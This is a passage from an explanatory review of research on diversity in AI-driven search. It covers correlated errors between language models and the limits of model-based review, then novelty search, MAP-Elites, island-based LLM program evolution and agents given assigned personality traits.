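Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. After accounting for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though on six of them the interval included zero. On a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Difference in meaning alone, which resembles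 the measure in the *Artificial Hivemind* study, barely predicted shared errors, with a correlation of −0.019 after accounting for accuracy.

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.216 explains about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, so a developer could not rely on the measure to choose a partner for a particular model. The correlation also does not show that making a model write differently would reduce the errors it shares with other models. The test covered questions with fixed answers, and the measure may not predict which approaches two research agents both fail to try.

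### Reviewers that miss the same faults

Developers often have one model check another's work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a judge model answered each question itself and marked the other model's answer correct if the two answers matched. Two models that give the same wrong answer will therefore mark each other correct.

Suppose one model answers questions with 60% accuracy, and a second model with 80% accuracy reviews the answers and approves those that match its own. Each question has three wrong options. If the models' errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, both are wrong on 8% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 2.7%, so the reviewer approves about one in 15 of the first model's mistakes. If, at the same accuracies, both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 9%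 of questions, and the reviewer approves more than one in five of the first model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer as a mistake. A weaker reviewer may therefore reject the solutions that only a stronger agent could find.

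*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, introduces a measure of similarity called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give to all the options, so it can detect when two models were both close to choosing the same wrong answer.

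Goel and colleagues used this measure and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. Goel and colleagues also report that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. A developer who replaces both the author model and the reviewer model with stronger ones could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

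These experiments compare answers to fixed questions, but a model reviewing another model's work can do more than answer the question again. It can run a program, look up a source or check each step of an argument, and may then find a mistake that it would have made itself. These checks work less well for an approach the first model never tried, because the work contains nothing about it to check. If neither model is likely to think of the approach, the reviewer is unlikely to point out the omission.

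Using a different company's model as the reviewer is a reasonable start, but the company name is a poor guide to how much the two models differ. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of author model and reviewer model on questions with known answers. Automatic tests and proof checkers can catch mistakes that both models share, but only in solutions that one of the models has proposed.

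## Archives, separate populations and assigned niches

An evolutionary search that keeps only its best-scoring candidates soon fills up with variants of one early success. Since at least the 1980s, designers have tried to prevent this, usually by protecting some candidates from competition with the best ones. They store unusual candidates in an archive, let several populations evolve separately, or compare each candidate only with others of its kind.

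### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied a simulated robot that has to find its way through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steers the robot, and evolution changes the network. In the ordinary version, a robot scores higher the closer it ends up to the goal, but the maze has dead ends near the goal. A robot stuck in a dead end 10 units from the goal, for example, would outscore one that had followed the correct route to a point 60 units away, so selection would remove the more promising robot.

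Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. If μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar robots in the current population and the archive, the score is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores about 4.7, and one whose neighbours stopped 10, 12 and 15 units away scores about 156. Robots that score above a set threshold enter the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has left.

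Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run. These are the numbers of runs that solved the maze:

| Selection based on | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than selecting robots at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many robots as novelty search to find a solution. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs even when Lehman and Stanley limited its archive to the latest 250 entries.

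### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Novelty search gives no credit for quality, so it may drop a good candidate that resembles earlier ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, a method that looks for the best candidate of every kind:

1. The designer chooses a performance score and a few features, and divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell.
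2. A program generates random candidates and places each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
3. The program picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate in it.
4. It measures the copy's features and performance. The copy enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant, which the program then discards.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

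Suppose a designer wants a fast walking robot and chooses two features, weight (light or heavy) and number of legs (two, four or six), which gives six cells. The program starts with three random robots. A is light with four legs and has a speed of 5. B is also light with four legs but has a speed of 3, so it loses its place to A. C is heavy with two legs and has a speed of 2. The next four copies are:

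| Parent | Copy | Features | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | heavy, four legs | 1 | stays, because the cell is empty |
| A | E | light, four legs | 4 | goes, because A is faster |
| D | F | heavy, six legs | 4 | stays, because the cell is empty |
| F | G | light, six legs | 7 | stays, because the cell is empty |

G is the fastest robot so far, and it descends from C and D, the two slowest. A search that kept only its two fastest robots would have started from A and B and dropped C immediately. Five of the six cells are now filled. The map doesn't show whether the empty cell, for light robots with two legs, is impossible to fill or the search hasn't found a way yet.

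Mouret and Clune tested the method on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns, with connection cost and modularity as the features. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a version of novelty search and random sampling, running each 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled the most cells, as intended, and also found the best single network. Good networks often descended from networks in distant parts of the map, as G did. Mouret and Clune call these results preliminary and attribute the better top score partly to the task, in which improving the score step by step leads to dead ends.

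### Separate populations in language-model program search

Features are harder to choose for programs than for robots. Separate populations, often called islands, avoid the need to choose them. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) lists parallel populations among the main parts of FunSearch, an early system in which a language model rewrites programs to make mathematical discoveries. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, also keeps a population of programs. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), language models propose changes, a scoring function evaluates the results, and later rounds build on the best programs.

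*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, follows both systems in using islands. Before each change, it picks an island at random and takes both the program to be changed and the examples shown to the language model from that island. A successful program therefore can't immediately take over the other islands. Programs occasionally migrate between islands, but each island's best program never migrates, so that the islands don't all end up with the same best program.

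Islands mainly preserve differences that arise by chance. If a single population has a 20% chance of settling on a less common approach, at least one of five independent islands will do so 67% of the time. If the chance is 0.001%, five islands raise it only to 0.005%. ShinkaEvolve's islands start from the same program and draw on the same set of language models, so they all have the same prior.

ShinkaEvolve has two further safeguards. When it picks a program to change, it can weight each one by

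weight = s / (1 + n)

where n is the number of offspring the program already has and s rises from 0 to 1 with its score. A program with the median score has s = 0.5. If it has no offspring, its weight is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a strong program with s = 0.9 and eight offspring. The system also converts each new program into an embedding before running it. If the similarity to any program on the island exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different.

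Lange and colleagues tested these safeguards on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Always changing the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing gains, while weighted selection kept improving the results. Filtering out near-duplicates helped substantially, and adding the language model's judgement helped only a little more. When they compared ways of choosing between language models, a mix that favoured the models with the best recent results beat an even mix, although they call this gain significant in one place and slight in another. They did not include the islands in these tests, so the islands' contribution is unknown.

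The safeguards did not prevent a narrow search when the starting point was strong. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve another agent's solutions to ten programming contests. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs often stayed close to the old ones. Staying close may have been the best use of only 50 rounds, since refinement often helps while small gains remain. Lange and colleagues see the closeness as a sign that the search may depend too heavily on its starting solution.

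Niching separates candidates by kind instead of by chance, so a new kind of program doesn't have to beat the best programs of other kinds. *Partition to Evolve* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) applies this to language-model search by using features of the programs to divide them into niches, which then cooperate in the search. The features also allow the use of older niching strategies, which need a way to tell which candidates are close together. Xu, Ye and Zhang (2026) report that language-model searches often settle too early, and they address this by keeping several categories of algorithm in the population.

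*PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) attributes early settling to fixed rules that discard intermediate programs. Its system records how each program came from its parents, so a language model can use this history when it plans the next change. The system also adds a phrase encouraging exploration to some requests, with a probability that falls from 50% to 25% over the search. PathWise found better route-planning methods in 500 evaluations than its competitors did in 1,000. These counts exclude the language-model calls that plan changes and criticise results, so the comparison does not establish that PathWise needs less computation.

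### Comparisons at equal cost

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Independent sampling asks a language model for programs from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Neither method has islands, niches or a filter for duplicates.

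Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Still, if islands and duplicate filters were essential for these problems, ShinkaEvolve should have had a clearer lead.

*ExpEvolve* (2026) compares search methods over repeated runs on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. After 200 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve averaged 462 spheres, with large differences between runs, while sequential sampling reached 582. ExpEvolve, a new system that records which ideas each program uses, also reached 582. It was slightly ahead of sequential sampling after 40 evaluations, at 578 to 564, but level with it after 80. When the same 200 evaluations were divided differently, ExpEvolve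 reached only 526.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how strong the simple methods are. It says they did not consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas that Gideoni and colleagues studied, and reports that they did worse in three areas of its own. But the method it proposes is also simpler than the evolutionary systems, so the dispute doesn't support using elaborate systems.

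Feedback itself can be valuable. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method was allowed 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone improved little after the first few, while three versions of evolutionary search kept improving. The comparison does not separate the benefit of building on good programs from any benefit of keeping varied ones.

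All of these comparisons measure the best score a search found, not how many regions it tried. A method could cover twice as many regions and score no higher if the extra ones contained nothing better.

### Differences that an archive does not record

An archive preserves variety only in the features it records. In the robot example, suppose some robots hop instead of walking. Hopping robots are slower at first but could become much faster after ten improvements. If walking robots already occupy every cell, each new hopping robot loses to the walker with the same weight and number of legs, and the program discards it. The map can be full without containing any hopping robots, and nothing in it would show that they are missing.

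Recording more features makes such gaps less likely but quickly increases the number of cells to fill. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. A search with 10,000 evaluations could then fill at most 1% of the cells, so most candidates would have no competitor and the archive would do little to improve quality.

Lehman and Stanley tested how the choice of features affects novelty search. In the hard maze, recording a robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of only at the end, gave each robot 400 recorded values but did not significantly slow the search. Novelty search has no cells to fill, so extra features hinder it less than they hinder MAP-Elites. With only 16 squares to tell positions apart, novelty search still solved the maze but needed about three times as many robots.

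When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats two robots at the same distance as identical, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the correct route. Once the archive contains the robot in the dead end, the robot on the correct route no longer counts as new. The 16 squares did less damage because they grouped only robots that were close together.

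Features can also reward differences that don't matter. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could always stop somewhere new outside the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2.

In language-model search, a model may be used to label each program's features. ExpEvolve has a language model read up to 4,000 characters of each program and mark which ideas it uses. If the model doesn't recognise an unusual idea, or the idea appears after the part it reads, the archive may treat the program as similar to ones it already holds. A model may also be worst at describing the programs it rarely proposes.

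### Agents with assigned preferences

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, each generated by a small neural network. A visitor chose a favourite, the site produced altered versions, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish the results for others to build on, so the site's collection worked as a shared archive. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each session ended with one published picture.

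To make the agents differ, Earle and colleagues had another Gemini model write up to 1,000 personality traits and assigned one at random to each session. The agent kept its trait throughout the session, much as an agent in seed sampling keeps its random numbers. These are the averages over six runs of each version, along with the results for random choices and for the original website:

| Who chose the pictures | Match with common objects | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
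|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no assigned trait | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 10 agents | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 100 agents | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Earle and colleagues calculate visual coverage from embeddings of the pictures and semantic coverage from embeddings of captions written by Gemini. In each case, they select 100 pictures that are far apart and find the smallest radius at which spheres around them contain all the others. Although they call it coverage, this measures diversity.

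With ten agents, visual coverage fell from 0.614 to 0.605, a difference within the margin of error, so ten agents may not have narrowed the search at all. Earle and colleagues do describe how they could. One agent, whose trait was to search for the dry red of terracotta, published many nearly identical red squares. Before each session, an agent saw 100 pictures from the archive, usually including some that suited its taste, so it could keep returning to them. With 1,000 agents, the sample was less likely to include a suitable picture, and an agent more often had to start from something unfamiliar.

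The version with 1,000 agents had the highest semantic coverage, about the same as people's. But 10% to 20% of its pictures were noisy, mostly grey patterns, and Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that are not there. If Gemini describes one such pattern as a forest and another as a face, semantic coverage rises even though a person would see two similar patterns. Gemini chose the pictures and also wrote the captions, so its mistakes could affect both.

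The match with common objects is a useful check because it compares the pictures with a fixed list of 1,824 things. With 1,000 agents it rose only from 0.087 to 0.088, so the extra variety brought the archive little closer to covering the list. However, people scored only 0.089.

Keeping varied pictures also does not ensure that an agent uses them. MAP-Elites picks its next parent at random, but Gemini kept building on the same few pictures, even when Earle and colleagues made some of its other choices random. A longer memory did not reliably help either. Agents that saw only the current set of pictures often published duplicates, and showing them one earlier step reduced the duplication. When they saw ten earlier steps, visual coverage fell to 0.512, and several runs produced large numbers of nearly identical soda cans.

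### Where new features and candidates could come from

Designers can add a feature when they notice that something is missing. Clune had worked on an earlier search in which soft robots rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, whatever settings the researchers tried. Mouret and Clune therefore made the amount of bone a feature of the map, so that the search would look for the best robot at each level. This depends on somebody knowing that the material was available and noticing that it was missing, which is much harder for an approach that nobody has thought of.

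People can also change the problem. On one of the nine mathematical problems, every method in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best circle arrangement in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them. Reformulations and hints both take expert time for each new problem, and hints can also steer every run towards the region the expert already favours. *AdaEvolve* (2026) argues that current systems rely on human intuition in this way because they cannot adjust their search to their own progress.

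Learning the features from data saves some of this work. But if the archive contains only walking robots, the program has no examples from which to learn the difference between walking and hopping. Features from a model trained on other data avoid this problem but bring in that model's blind spots, as the noisy pictures may have done. New features also change which candidates count as similar, so the program has to sort the archive again, and it can't recover candidates it discarded under the old features.

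Random changes do not depend on a language model's prior. In the experiment without selection, Gurkan and colleagues found that random mutation kept reaching new program structures while the language model repeated itself. However, random changes usually reduce quality. When Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of Gemini's choices within a session with random ones, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and the match with common objects held steady. When they replaced all of them, the match fell to 0.082 and visual coverage to 0.610. A random change can produce a hopping robot, but an archive that doesn't record hopping will discard it if a faster walker occupies its cell.

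Outside information can introduce approaches that a model would not propose on its own. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) argues that AlphaEvolve is limited in the ideas it can generate without such information, and adds research to the search. Finding, reading and checking sources takes extra computation. If separate agents all read the same papers, they may also become more alike, as probably happened when nearly every proposal for reducing sycophancy used one training method. And published work mostly describes approaches that somebody has already tried.
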